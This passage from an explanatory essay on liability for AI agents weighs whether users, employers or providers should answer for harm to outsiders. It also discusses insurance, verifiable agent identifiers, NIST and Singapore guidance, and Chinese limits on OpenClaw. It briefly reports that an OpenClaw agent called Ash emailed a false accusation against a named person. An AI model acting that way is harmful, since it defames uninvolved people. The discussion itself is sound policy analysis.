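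An employer can usually answer for what an agent does. Employers already answer for most wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong, and it would be odd if a company could avoid this by giving the same work to software. Employers also decide which accounts an agent can reach. The argument is weaker when an employee connects a consumer product such as Muse without asking, although it is also weaker when an employee ignores the rules in other ways.

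Providers can prevent harm on the largest scale because a fix to the harness protects every customer at once. They can also spread the cost of accidents across their subscriptions. The Australian review notes that developers have the clearest view of what their models do. The main objection to holding providers responsible is that they don't choose the tasks. If a provider had to pay for every bad outcome, it would probably remove the features that let agents act unprompted, or charge careful owners for the mistakes of careless ones.

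These positions affect outsiders quite differently. Ash, one of the OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos*, emailed its contacts a false accusation against a named person.

| Who answers | The photographer | The person Ash accused | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Must pursue the manager personally | Can claim from Ash's owner, if that person can be found and can pay | Can claim from OpenAI |
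| Employer | Can claim from a company they already know | Has a claim only if Ash was working for an organisation | Can claim from OpenAI |
| Provider | Must show that the agent failed, when the instruction may have been at fault | Must choose between the maker of the model and the makers of OpenClaw | Can claim from OpenAI |

For ordinary errands, the outsider should be able to claim from the person or organisation in whose name the agent acted. The photographer shouldn't have to work out whether the model, the harness or the manager caused the mistake. The company has the records, so it can investigate that and then recover the money from the provider if the product was at fault. A $240 cap would largely block that recovery, so the arrangement works only if lawmakers or large customers can get providers to accept more liability.

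Holding the owner liable works badly when the harm is large and the owner can't pay for it, as with a student using a free agent. Many countries deal with the same problem in road accidents by requiring drivers to have insurance. Owners could take out similar cover for agents that can spend money or publish in their name, but insurers would need an accident rate to set a price, and no published data provides one.

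### Identifying an agent from outside

An outsider can bring a claim over what an agent did only if they know whose agent it was. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that other people and services can check, perhaps with a link to its history of incidents. A website could use the identifier to report a problem or to block one agent without blocking everyone who uses the same product.

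Part of this already exists. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it added a cryptographic signature to the agent's web requests so that sites could verify that they came from OpenAI. The signature identifies the provider but not the agent's owner, which is probably the right default because people don't want every shop to know who is comparing its prices. Number plates work similarly, since a stranger can write one down but usually needs the authorities to find out whose it is.

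If the network around the agent had attached an identifier that the model couldn't remove, Services Australia might have traced the Medicare breach in June instead of September, though somebody would still have had to notice the break-in. Criminals would leave identifiers off their agents, so a missing one would mean little unless most honest agents had them. Honest providers have a reason not to add them, because a site that can recognise an agent can also refuse to serve it. Amazon, for example, wanted Perplexity's agent to identify itself and then wanted it off the site.

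### Official standards and restrictions

The US standards agency, NIST, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In a related paper, one of its centres asks how organisations should identify agents, authorise them, and keep records that tie an action to both an agent and a person. If companies adopt common methods, it could become much easier to trace who was responsible for an action. NIST's standards are voluntary and don't determine who pays, but courts may consider them when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

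Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and divide duties clearly among developers, deployers and users. It also stresses that people remain accountable. The framework isn't law, but a company could use it to write the contract terms that the launch company lacked, such as who must keep the logs and who pays when an agent contacts an outsider by mistake.

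In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some of these organizations told staff who had already installed it to report this for a security check. At the same time, local governments such as Shenzhen's Longgang district were offering support to businesses that built on OpenClaw, so the concern was about where the agent ran rather than agents in general.

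A restriction like this is easy to understand, and it protects the public from an agent with access to a bank's or ministry's files. It also makes responsibility clearer, because an employee who installs OpenClaw anyway has broken an explicit rule. But it covers only the organisation's own use, so a ministry that bans agents from its computers will still receive emails, forms and website visits from agents that other people run.
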